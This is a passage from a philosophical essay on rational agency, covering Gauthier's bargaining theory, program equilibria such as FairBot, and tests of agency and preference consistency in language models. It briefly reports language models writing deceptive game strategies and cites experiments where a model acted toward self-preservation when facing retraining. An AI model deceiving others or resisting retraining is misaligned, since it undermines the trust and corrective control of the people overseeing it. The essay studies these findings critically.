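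The economist Ken Binmore made a different objection, that Gauthier had not found a reason to cooperate in the original game. If other people can see Ruth's disposition and she cannot go back on it, the choice that matters is the earlier one between dispositions. That choice is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma and can have a different solution. If they can't see her disposition, or if she can still change her mind, keeping the book remains the better choice whatever Paul does.

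In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) presses the problem about changing one's mind by dividing the process into stages. The players adopt dispositions, look at each other's, and then act. Suppose Paul has seen that Ruth is a constrained maximiser and has sent his book. Her disposition can no longer benefit her, since nothing she does now can affect what Paul has done. It can only make her send a book she would rather keep. So the reasoning that led her to adopt the disposition should now lead her to drop it. If Paul is rational, he will foresee this and keep his book.

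MacIntosh considers several replies Gauthier could make. In one, Ruth adopts a disposition that she can't get rid of. Paul could then rely on her, but she would send the book because the disposition forced her to, as a compulsion would. This explains why she cooperates, but it doesn't make her cooperation a rational choice.

Gauthier might instead say that keeping a commitment is rational if making it was best. But once Paul's book is on its way, it would be best for Ruth to commit herself to keeping her own book, and she still has time to do so before she acts. She would then have two conflicting commitments that both pass this test. MacIntosh thinks that if either should take priority, it is the more recent one, because it reflects her present circumstances.

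A better response compares whole courses of action. Ruth gets 2 if she becomes trustworthy and stays that way, but 1 if Paul can see that she would cheat in the end. MacIntosh answers that this comparison was correct before Paul acted, but that what is best overall from now on has since changed. Here he relies on something like the principle Gustafsson used in his money pumps, that only the options still available matter.

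We had good reason to doubt that principle in the case of the egg and the album. But Thornley's policy never required Ruth to act against her preferences, whereas keeping her agreement with Paul does. Her position is closer to that of the self-torturer at his chosen stopping point. So someone can accept that the past matters in the case of the album and still think that Ruth should keep her book. MacIntosh's objection succeeds on the usual meaning of "rational act". Gauthier can avoid it only by changing that meaning, and he can't justify the change just by showing that his kind of agent does better overall.

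MacIntosh proposes that Ruth change her preferences instead of constraining them. Before she deals with Paul, she could come to prefer cooperating with people whose preferences are like hers. If he does the same, each will send a book because that is now what each most wants, and neither will have a reason to back out. On this view, a set of preferences is rational to have only if no other set would serve those same preferences better. The preferences in Ruth's table fail this test when Paul can see them, because they get her 1, while the new ones would get her 2 as measured by the old ones.

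This keeps the maximising theory of action and extends it to the choice of what to want. Unlike the drug that would make Ruth love the cruise ship, the change leaves her better off by both her original preferences and her new ones. But it requires her to acquire a sincere preference because having it would be useful, and it isn't clear that people can do this at will. And by the time she sends the book, she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore would presumably not object to her choice then, because he never denied that people with other preferences may cooperate.

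### Programs that read each other

A computer program can have a commitment that is both visible and fixed, so it avoids some of these difficulties. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player, instead of choosing an act, submits a program that can read the other player's program before it produces a move. Suppose Ruth and Paul both submit the following:

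*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Paul submits anything else, Ruth's program will defect and he will get at most 1. Neither player can gain if only that player changes programs, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. He also proved, more generally, that programs can support any feasible pair of expected payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself whatever the other did.

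Comparing texts is a crude way of recognising a partner. If Paul's program has an extra space in it, or gives the same instructions in another order, Ruth's will defect against it. A better program would respond to what the other program does, as Danielson's conditional cooperator was meant to. But if each program works out the other's move by running the other program, neither will ever finish.

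In 2014 Barasz and colleagues found a way out by using proofs. Their program FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It is not obvious what two copies of FairBot will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The answer follows from a result in logic known as Löb's theorem:

If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P.

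Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P is provable, each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperate itself, which makes P true. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, and both copies cooperate. The two programs need not have the same text, and neither can be exploited as long as the system proves only truths.

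FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against an unconditional cooperator. The two programs thus behave much like Danielson's conditional and reciprocal cooperators, and the dispute over the moral monster arises again.

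Economists can describe this without giving up the view that rationality belongs to acts. Submitting a program is an act, and it is the best one available given what the other player submits. After that, the players have no choices left, so neither can gain by defecting later. This is what Binmore's objection would lead us to expect. Tennenholtz, and Barasz and colleagues, showed what becomes possible in the game of choosing dispositions without needing to claim that cooperation is rational in the original game.

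But if we want to assess the programs themselves, Danielson's approach fits well. We learn little about a program from its move against one opponent. An unconditional cooperator and FairBot both cooperate with FairBot, so we can tell them apart only by considering how they would respond to other programs.

In 2025 Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs to compete in games of this kind and adapt them over repeated rounds. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some aimed at the highest payoff, and some were deceptive. Deception is possible because a player can read a program without understanding what it will do. Unlike a player who submits one program for good, a model that can rewrite its program between rounds has a chance to reconsider, as Ruth does when Paul's book is in the post.

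### From dispositions to deliberation

By 2013 Gauthier had replaced constrained maximisation with what he called Pareto-optimisation. A result is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The result when both players keep their books is not Pareto-optimal, because both would be better off with the swap. In 2016 he wrote of a capacity to deliberate, which is closer to the language of the capacity account than his earlier talk of dispositions.

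The new wording changes what he has to defend. If rationality were a disposition to cooperate with others like oneself, Ruth would be irrational whenever she lacked it, and we would have to explain how the disposition's rationality makes each of her acts rational. If rationality is instead an ability to deliberate, he needn't defend either claim. Someone with this ability can consider her options one at a time or compare whole courses of action, and she may decide to keep her word or break it. Philosophers who agree that Ruth has the ability can still disagree about whether she should send Paul the book.

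## Can a capacity test be applied to an artificial system?

Programs such as FairBot respond to other programs' choices, which requires one of the abilities that a capacity account of rationality includes. It is less clear whether a machine can have the others, or whether words like "prefer" and "discover" apply to machines. A tester has to settle these questions before giving a machine a test of planning or foresight, because otherwise she can't say what a pass would mean.

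### The governor and the delivery vehicle

Lune defines an agent as the author of an action that results from its ability to make choices. He thinks being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. His first non-human example is the flyball governor, a device that regulates a steam engine. The engine turns a shaft with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the shaft speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the shaft slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

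In a note, Lune concedes that it may seem inappropriate to say that the governor deliberates, but he thinks we can see it as authoring its behaviour in accordance with the forces on the balls. This seems too generous. A stone falling off a bridge also moves in accordance with the forces on it, and nobody would call it the author of its fall. Unlike the stone, the governor corrects departures from a certain speed, but it never chooses between alternatives. Lune does not claim that the governor is rational, and it would fail his first condition, the ability to identify relationships between states of affairs. Closing the valve slows the engine, but the governor has no information about this connection that it could use in any other way.

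Lune makes the bolder claim that the automatically guided vehicles that carry parts to assembly lines in car factories meet the requirements of a rational agent. Sensors register each vehicle's location, the parts it has on board and the speed of the line. Its computer evaluates the consequences of delivering certain parts to certain places and finds the sequence that maximises the speed of the line while allowing for replenishment. The vehicle then makes the deliveries. Lune does not apply his four conditions to the vehicle one by one.

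The vehicle does well on relating states of affairs. Suppose it needs five minutes to reach either station 4 or station 9, and three minutes to get from one to the other. Station 4 will run out of parts in six minutes. The best order then depends on how long the parts at station 9 will last:

| Order of delivery | Station 9 has parts for 9 minutes | Station 9 has parts for 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
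| Station 4 first | Neither station stops | Station 9 stops for 3 minutes |
| Station 9 first | Station 4 stops for 2 minutes | Station 4 stops for 2 minutes |

If the vehicle switches to station 9 when supplies there run low, it may be using information about how its deliveries affect the line, or it may be looking up answers that a programmer stored in a table, like the one in Block's machine. To find out which, we could close the aisle between the stations and enter the new journey time. A computer that calculates arrival times would still find the best order, while a table made for the old layout would be right only by luck.

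A rational agent must also identify the state it prefers and act to bring it about. The vehicle acts by carrying out whichever possible sequence its computer ranks highest, which is enough for a preference on the behavioural reading. On the mental reading, we would need some reason to think that the vehicle has a preference of its own, because the ranking may reflect only what the factory's managers want.

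Lune's chapter on non-human agents makes this doubt harder to dismiss. He imagines showing a thermostat to Thales, an early Greek philosopher, who might well conclude that the box on the wall intends to regulate the temperature. He also imagines a programmer who plays chess against her own program. With enough time to work through its 4,000 lines of code after every move, she could beat it, but in a timed match she does better by treating the program as if it wanted to win. Lune uses these cases to argue that it can be useful to ascribe beliefs and desires even to things that are not rational agents. So the usefulness of saying that the delivery vehicle wants to keep the line moving doesn't prove that the vehicle is a rational agent.

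The case that the vehicle can redescribe actions as practices is weaker. Its computer assesses a whole sequence of stops rather than just the next one, much as Ruth considered a year of running rather than one wet evening. But Ruth herself thought of treating her runs as one practice, whereas the programmer decided in advance that the vehicle would compare sequences. If waiting near the busiest station between rounds would help, the computer could not discover this unless the programmer had made waiting one of its options.

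Nothing in Lune's description suggests that the vehicle can discover its preferences among practices. It finds out which sequence scores highest by a standard it already has. When Ruth tries swimming for a month, she may learn that she cares about company more than she thought, and this changes how she ranks the alternatives. A vehicle that tried two routines for a week each would learn which one kept the line moving but nothing new about its preferences. So the description suggests at most that the vehicle meets the first two conditions.

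### The case for applying the tests

Other definitions require less. List and Pettit's, for instance, requires only representations, motivations and the capacity to act on both, which even their bottle-righting robot is meant to have. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) shows how their definition could be applied to a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model represents how things are through its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and through its activity as it processes a text. The user's instructions and any further training in how to behave specify how things should be. The model acts by producing text or, if it controls a robot arm, by doing things such as moving a bowl to the sink when asked.

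Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, uses List and Pettit's account to compare machines with firms. She asks whether what a system does makes rational sense given the states we ascribe to it. Suppose a thermostat is set to 25 degrees and registers 15. If it isn't broken and it cools the room to 10, we can't regard it as a rational agent. If it heats the room, its behaviour makes sense and we can explain it as if the thermostat were rational, though Laukyte adds that the thermostat need not want or intend anything. We already judge whether firms act rationally without looking for a conscious mind inside them, and she thinks we can judge machines the same way.

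One might object that a firm, unlike a machine, has members who understand what it is doing. Laukyte notes that List and Pettit themselves seem to reject the comparison between groups and machines, since they contrast a "bare-bones" robot with the full agency of groups. She answers that she has a much wider class of artificial agents in mind. That is fair, because the limits of one simple robot are no reason to exclude more complex machines, but it doesn't address the objection about a firm's members.

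A definition can also avoid the comparison with people and firms. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents as systems that can perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action in several domains, with limited external control. Their definition does not require humanlike mental states. They point out that a robot might find its way around a room and carry out complicated tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. We can test whether the robot still gets to the door after we move the furniture, whatever we think about its beliefs.

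### Does it matter where the goals come from?

Computer scientists have disagreed about whose goals an artificial agent must pursue. In definitions collected by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Michael Wooldridge (1999) describes agents as computer systems that act autonomously to meet their "design objectives", while Franklin and Graesser (1997) require an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda". The delivery vehicle easily meets Wooldridge's definition, but arguably not Franklin and Graesser's.

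Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think that current AI systems lack even basic agency because they only optimise outcomes that people have specified for them, so their goal-directedness is more apparent than real. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive.

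Chai and Railton agree that people still set most of the goals of AI agents. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car forms only the plans and smaller goals it needs to get there. But Chai and Railton regard this as a feature of current AI agents, not as part of what agency is. Animals and people are more flexible because they revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans. A machine that can't do this has a lower profile of agency but can still be an agent.

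Their view is more convincing. The bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either, since natural selection built it in. And if a hospital manager tells Ruth, our nurse, to clear ten beds by noon, she may reason very well about how to do it even though the goal is not hers.

The charge that the goals are "pre-programmed" also fits the delivery vehicle better than a language model. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that engineers write the general procedure for training a language model, but not the concepts and rules of behaviour that the model ends up with. So even its developers may have to test the model to find out what it tends to pursue.

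Formosa and colleagues make a stronger case about full autonomy. They describe an autonomous person as someone who can generate and revise her own goals and reflect on the values behind them. They compare current AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values come from outside and who cannot critically revise them. But a woman who has absorbed her oppressors' values may still compare outcomes, foresee consequences and keep to a plan. We would say that she lacks autonomy but is still a rational agent. The comparison therefore gives us a reason to test separately whether a machine can revise its goals, but no reason to rule out testing its other capacities.

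### Does an agent need a living body?

Formosa and colleagues also draw on enactivism, the view that thinking arises from the interaction between a living body and its surroundings. A bacterium has to keep itself alive, so food and poison matter to it. On this view, its movements are purposeful because it has something at stake. A computer running a program has nothing comparable at stake.

We could build a robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low, but, as an enactivist would point out, it would not repair and rebuild itself as a cell does. Of the abilities on the lists, self-repair has no obvious connection with foresight, such as working out which station will run out of parts first. It has more to do with preferring one outcome to another, because a living thing has a reason to prefer some outcomes that does not depend on anybody's instructions. Someone persuaded by this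 could accept that a machine foresees consequences and still deny that it has preferences. Chai and Railton, who are more permissive, see little reason to deny some claim to agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty, provided we keep its limits in mind.

As part of the enactivist case, Formosa and colleagues hold that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens or go beyond their training. If this is true, it counts against the models on most lists of capacities. But we can check this claim, and the answer may differ from one system to another. Chai and Railton describe recent methods that let an agent adapt its reasoning during a task. No result of this kind would satisfy someone who thinks that only living things can be agents, because her objection does not depend on how well the machine performs.

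### Understanding and consciousness

Lune's conditions require an agent to identify, prefer and discover, and one might think that only something conscious can do these things. If so, no test of behaviour could show that a machine meets the conditions.

Many philosophers don't think that agency requires consciousness. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems are agents, but they grant that basic agency doesn't require consciousness, since a bacterium can act purposefully without being aware of anything. Sekatskaya goes further by relying on functionalism, which defines mental states by the roles they play. On this view, a state inside a machine is a belief if it plays the role that a belief plays in us, whether or not having it feels like anything. Those who accept functionalism can therefore test whether verbs like "believe" apply to a machine, but others can't rely on this test.

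Chai and Railton narrow the problem by distinguishing two kinds of consciousness. A being has phenomenal consciousness if it has experiences, such as pains or the look of a colour, and access consciousness if it can represent its own mental states and use this awareness to guide what it thinks and does. They see little reason to believe that existing AI agents have phenomenal consciousness. A system that builds a model of itself may have the beginnings of access consciousness. Of the abilities on the lists, self-assessment most obviously needs access consciousness, and none of the others obviously needs experiences.

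Dai finds a different kind of resistance in the philosopher Charles Taylor. On what she calls the mechanistic view, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, as in List and Pettit's definition. On the volitional view, an agent actively makes decisions in accordance with its own desires, and an AI system does not qualify. Taylor complains that the mechanistic view treats a person as a powerful calculator of possibilities, values, probabilities and costs. He is objecting to treating skill at planning as everything that matters about a person, so a capacity test can still show whether a machine can plan.

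### Which thing is taking the test?

A delivery vehicle is one machine, so we know what we are testing. This is harder to identify with a language agent, which consists of a language model with tools, a memory and a loop that lets it act repeatedly. When the agent does something clever, the capacity it shows could belong to the network, to the character the network plays or to the whole system.

According to Chai and Railton, a language model on its own is a statistical model of text and cannot act except by responding to prompts. But if you ask an agent built on one to buy a cinema ticket, it might check the schedules and reviews without being told to, consider which films you have liked, and make the purchase. Suppose the agent also uses an ordinary calendar program that rejects any film that clashes with your working hours. If the language model picks a film on Tuesday when you are at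 work, the calendar program rejects it, and the agent buys a ticket for Thursday instead. The agent as a whole avoided a consequence that the language model had missed, and it would lose this ability without the calendar program.

Lune warns that a firm with rational members need not be rational, just as an aeroplane made of light parts need not be light. With language agents, we also have to avoid the opposite mistake of crediting one part, the network, with everything the whole system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore describe particular set-ups, with one profile for ChatGPT-3.5 on its own and another for Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tools.

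It can also be unclear whether a language model's preferences belong to the network or to the character it plays. Companies usually train a model to answer as a helpful assistant, but the same network can also write the lines of a reckless gambler. The assistant might choose a certain £50 over a coin toss that pays £90 or nothing, while the gambler might choose the toss. There may be no answer to which option the network itself prefers. An actor who plays a fool needs a good memory to perform the role, but the foolish aims belong to the role. Similarly, the preferences we find in a test might belong to the character, and the ability to predict an action's results to the network.

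Sekatskaya also considers the view of Beckmann and Butlin (2026) that the best candidate for a subject is the "virtual instance", roughly the running of a model within a single conversation. During a conversation, internal states carry information forward from one word to the next, which provides some psychological continuity. If this is right, an examiner who asks a hundred questions in a hundred separate conversations has examined a hundred subjects. Inconsistent answers would then be like disagreement among a hundred people, and not a fault in any one of them. If the examiner is testing the network instead, the inconsistency counts against it.

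Which parts of a system to include in a test depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know whether its booking system will cause clashes should test the whole system, including the calendar. A researcher who wants to know what a network has learned from training should test it without the calendar. The examiner should state what she is testing and keep it the same throughout. Otherwise she may, for example, credit the network with an ability that it has only when it can use the calendar.

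### Two proposals from 2026

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that for us to hold an AI system responsible for what it does, it must have commitments to the relevant norms, such as the rules of the road. He doubts that we can detect these commitments by looking for beliefs inside a network, because existing methods of reading beliefs from a network's internal states fail even when someone merely negates a sentence. He therefore proposes a behavioural test.

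The examiner chooses a goal and an environment, so she does not have to know what the system really wants. She then considers the system's constraints C, such as limited memory, time or information, and the set S(C) of strategies open to it under those constraints. The system is resource-rational if no strategy in S(C) would do better at reaching the goal than the one it uses. Next she changes the constraints to C′. If the system switches strategies where necessary, so that no strategy in S(C′) would do better, it has shown what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal.

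A rule for choosing chess moves, for instance, may be excellent for a program that can look five moves ahead but poor for one that can look fifty ahead. A program that keeps the old rule after getting more computing power fails the test. The delivery vehicle would also fail if engineers doubled the number of parts it could carry and it kept making the same short rounds.

Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment. It is necessary because a system that gives up as soon as things get difficult was never committed. He thinks it is sufficient because a system that keeps doing its best as conditions change, and takes every chance to improve, is doing what a committed person does. Commitments can also be stronger or weaker. If B(X) is the set of constraints under which X stops doing its best, then

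X is more committed than Y if B(X) is a proper subset of B(Y).

Someone who would eat meat only if she were starving is more committed to being vegan than someone who would eat it either if she were starving or to avoid offending a host. We can't rank the first person against someone who would eat meat only to avoid offending a host, because neither person's set of exceptions contains the other's.

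He applies the test to language models by giving them misleading information. The early model GPT-3 correctly answered that 3 + 3 is 6 but often gave in when a user insisted on 7, while GPT-4 kept answering 6. He contrasts this with image generators that, when asked for a room without an elephant, drew one, apologised and then drew another. He concludes that language models have genuine commitments, but that these are limited and unlike ours.

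The GPT-4 example is only slight evidence for this, since a model could hold firm on simple sums and give way on everything else. The claim that the capacity is sufficient for commitment is also doubtful. Suppose an improved delivery vehicle could find the best new plan after every blocked aisle, weak battery and extra trailer. By Fleig-Goldstein's standard, it would be committed to keeping the line moving, at least within limits. He might accept this, because he thinks that even dogs have weak commitments. But he begins with the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's idea that a committed person is prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, whereas the vehicle only finds the next best plan. His test seems better suited to measuring how flexibly a system pursues a goal, which is what a capacity account needs. It would still be hard to carry out in full, because the examiner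 has to know the best strategy under each set of constraints.

Sekatskaya's proposal is a list of five conditions for being a genuine digital agent:

- Self-preservation: keeping track of its own continued operation and protecting it.
- Action initiation: starting to act by itself.
- Continuity over time: carrying its beliefs, intentions and dispositions forward.
- Weak reasons-responsiveness: recognising reasons and regulating its behaviour accordingly.
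- A stable personality frame: keeping its basic values, preferences and ways of reasoning as it changes.

Sekatskaya borrows the standard for reasons-responsiveness from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets it if, in at least some other possible situation where it had sufficient reason to act differently, it would recognise that reason and act on it, even if it doesn't always do what it has most reason to do. The agent must also meet her other four conditions. She thinks that current models show some reasons-responsiveness, for example when they have to be both honest and helpful about a friend's mediocre novel. She also credits them with a degree of self-preservation, citing experiments on how a model behaved when it faced retraining. She therefore calls them emergent agents. Genuine digital agents would also need a lasting memory and a stable personality,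 which she expects future systems to have.

"At least some" is a very weak requirement. A system that ignored good reasons in 999 situations and responded to one in the thousandth would meet it, although on Jaster's account of abilities its success rate would be far too low for it to have the ability to respond to reasons. An examiner who wants to know whether a system is reliable needs to know how often it succeeds.

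The self-preservation condition has the opposite fault. Sekatskaya includes it because an agent with long-term goals must keep operating to reach them. But a dying woman who has stopped caring how long she lives can still decide sensibly who should get her house. If she is a rational agent, a machine should not fail the test merely because it doesn't try to avoid being switched off.

### How the purpose of a test sets its bar

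These definitions differ in how demanding they are, partly because they serve different purposes. Laukyte wants to know whether machines should have rights. She observes that a thermostat may pass a test of rationality but that nobody would give it rights for that, so she also requires an agent to interact with others, be capable of responsibility and qualify as a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help governments decide how closely to supervise AI systems. They use degrees of autonomy because a system that follows a fixed procedure may need much less supervision than one that decides for itself what to do.

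A test of outward behaviour has long worked in contract law. In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, Linarelli (2019) explains that English and American courts judge an agreement by what the parties said and did, not by what they were thinking. The American judge Learned Hand wrote that even if twenty bishops proved that someone had meant something unusual by his words, the law would hold him to their usual meaning, unless there was a mutual mistake or something of that kind. Linarelli compares this to Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He argues that an AI with general enough abilities could be a party to a contract if it acted as if it intended to be bound.

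This rule makes sense because people can't read each other's minds. If Ruth agrees to sell her car, the buyer needs to be able to rely on what she says, and the same would be true if he were buying from a machine. But the courts developed the rule to settle whether an agreement exists between people whom the law already recognises as able to make one. They often decline to hold young children to their bargains, however clearly the children agreed. Linarelli accepts that contract law may be unable to decide who counts as a legal person. Outward conduct could therefore show what a machine had agreed to, but the law would need some other reason to treat it as a party.

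Dai reports that List and Pettit set three further conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge which option is better, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai grants that an AI system might come to represent complex moral judgements, but she questions whether it could act on them. A language model that can only produce text may judge correctly that someone needs an ambulance but have no way to send one.

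We would also need to decide which failures to excuse. Fleig-Goldstein imagines drivers who miss a change in the speed limit. One who missed the sign because another car was overtaking dangerously has an excuse, one who was upset about work deserves a fine, and one who is repeatedly drunk should lose his licence. Language models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long document while using what comes before and after it. If a machine misses a safety instruction this way, we have no settled practice for deciding whether it is more like the first driver or the last. A factory manager need not settle this to find out whether a delivery vehicle will cope with a new layout, but a court would have to settle it before assigning blame for an accident.

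## Do language models have ordered preferences?

Ranking outcomes is the easiest of the listed capacities to test in a language model, because a researcher can offer the model two options and record which it picks. Since 2023, researchers have collected many thousands of these choices and checked whether a single ordering fits them. They borrowed the method from economists, who have long used it on shoppers' choices.

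### How to test choices for consistency

Suppose Ruth, our nurse, spends £10 a week on apples and pears, and the prices change from one week to the next:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What Ruth buys for £10 | What the other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £8 |

In week 1 Ruth could have bought the week 2 basket and had £2 left for more fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, her choice reveals that she prefers 2 apples and 4 pears to 4 apples and 2 pears. Her choice in week 2 reveals the opposite preference, so no single ordering fits both choices.

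Ruth has violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains that this axiom rules out cycles. If a chain of choices reveals that one basket is at least as good as another, no choice may directly reveal that the other is strictly better. With only two goods, the axiom is equivalent to Samuelson's weak axiom. With three or more, it is stricter, because it also rules out longer cycles in which no two choices directly contradict each other.

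Real shoppers make small mistakes, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. The usual measure is the critical cost-efficiency index, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper. To calculate it, we compare Ruth's basket only with what she could have bought for a fraction e of her £10. If e is 0.9, we allow her £9, the rejected basket still costs less than that, and the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, we allow her £8, which is what the rejected basket cost. Neither choice then reveals a strict preference, and the contradiction disappears. Any higher value of e brings it back, so Ruth's index is 0.8. She chooses roughly like someone who has an ordering but wastes up to a fifth of her money.

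A high score means little if the test is easy. If Ruth's budget one week let her buy everything she could buy in the other week and more, none of her choices could contradict each other. A person can also score well by following a simple habit. Someone who always spends half her money on apples and half on pears will score 1 at any prices, though she never compares two baskets.

### Early tests on GPT

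In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets of this kind for choices about risk, time, social preferences and food. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so a simple habit might have been enough to produce these scores.

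Later studies of the same kind had less uniform results. *Revealed Rationality* reports that Wen (2025) made a model's choices substantially less consistent by telling it to play a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. Seror (2024) extended the test to moral choices and found differences between models.

In 2024 Raman and colleagues published STEER, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) for assessing the economic rationality of language models. Critics soon complained that work like this treated a model's preferences as isolated answers, when the interesting question was whether they were consistent with one another.

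### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, the critics Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options, so the result for each pair was a proportion, such as 80 per cent for the kayak. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that picked the pairs likely to be most informative.

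To turn the proportions into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the kayak has an average of 1, a horse has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. If they also predict choices that it did not use, then one ordering plus random noise describes the model well.

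Mazeika and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found these trends:

| What they measured | How it changed in more capable models |
|---|---|
| How decisively the model chose | It became more decisive |
| How often three outcomes formed a cycle | Cycles became rarer, below 1% in the largest models |
| How well fitted utilities predicted other choices | Accuracy rose steadily |
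| How far the utility of a gamble was from its expected utility | The gap shrank |
| How often the model named its highest-ranked option in answer to an open question | It did so more often, over 60% of the time in the largest models |

If a model chose between every pair of outcomes by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The measured rate was below 1 per cent. The largest models also seemed to value some outcomes as means to others, such as working hard because it leads to promotion. When the researchers described a world in which hard work made promotion less likely, this pattern disappeared.

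The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict the utility of an outcome from the network's internal activity while it read the description. In larger models, the probe did almost as well as utilities fitted to the model's choices. This makes it harder to argue that the ordering is only a statistical pattern in the answers. But a probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so the result is weaker evidence that the ordering guides what the model does.

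The evidence for completeness is less convincing. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a rough sign of it, but a model that picks each option half the time could be indifferent between them, which is consistent with a complete ranking, or it could have no ranking of them, like Tom, the would-be clarinettist. The only permitted answers were "A" and "B", so no model could answer that it had no ranking.

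*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that larger models became more rational on questions about beliefs but more human-like on questions about preferences. For example, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more human-like investment decisions than smaller models because the visual prominence of a stock's price movements affected them more.

### Do wording and order decide the answer?

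*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether models keep the same preferences when only the form of a question changes. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were given 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The tests varied whether the answer options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

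They also had models compare 600 pairs of job cover letters with much the same content but different tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking a model to give its reasons before its rating greatly changed its preferences between some tones, especially between a long-term and a short-term outlook. It made almost no difference for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

These results seem to conflict with *Utility Engineering*, where the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same across seven languages, with typing errors, under different labels, and in the middle of long records of software work. But Mazeika and colleagues measured how closely whole rankings agreed, and two rankings that include both an asteroid impact and a free kayak can agree closely overall even if they put many similar outcomes in a different order. Khan and colleagues' cover letters,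 by contrast, differed only in tone. Both results could be correct if models rank very different outcomes reliably and similar ones unreliably.

The order of the options also affects what a model chooses. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. When the sum was $10,000 it picked the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it picked the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that their utilities predicted choices better after they averaged over both orders. This is weak evidence, because their formula has no term for position, so averaging out position should improve the fit whatever caused the effect. The car example is better evidence, since position mattered only when the two options were fairly close in value.

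Even so, the model may have a gap between the car and the money rather than indifference. The small-improvement test would help show which. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose the money in both orders when the sum rises to $3,050. If it keeps picking A until the sum is much larger, it behaves more like Tom, whom a £500 raise did not sway. A jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too big to distinguish a gap from indifference.

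*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds a simpler check, using the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. If both answer labels stand for the same thing, such as £10, the model should give each label a probability of one half. Any difference from one half shows how strongly the labels or their order affect the model's answers, and we can measure this before testing whether it has preferences.

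### Does a forced choice create a preference?

In the best-known finding of *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from the same 11 countries on two scales. On the four-point scale, it had to lean one way or the other, and it ranked some countries above others. The five-point scale also allowed "no preference", and GPT-4o chose that for every pair.

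Perhaps the ranking only reflected how the model breaks ties, just as someone who has to call heads or tails may usually call heads without caring how the coin lands. But "no preference" is not necessarily the more honest answer, because companies train their models to be even-handed and a model could learn to give this reply as a result. Mazeika and colleagues had already remarked that the model might deny favouring any country if asked directly.

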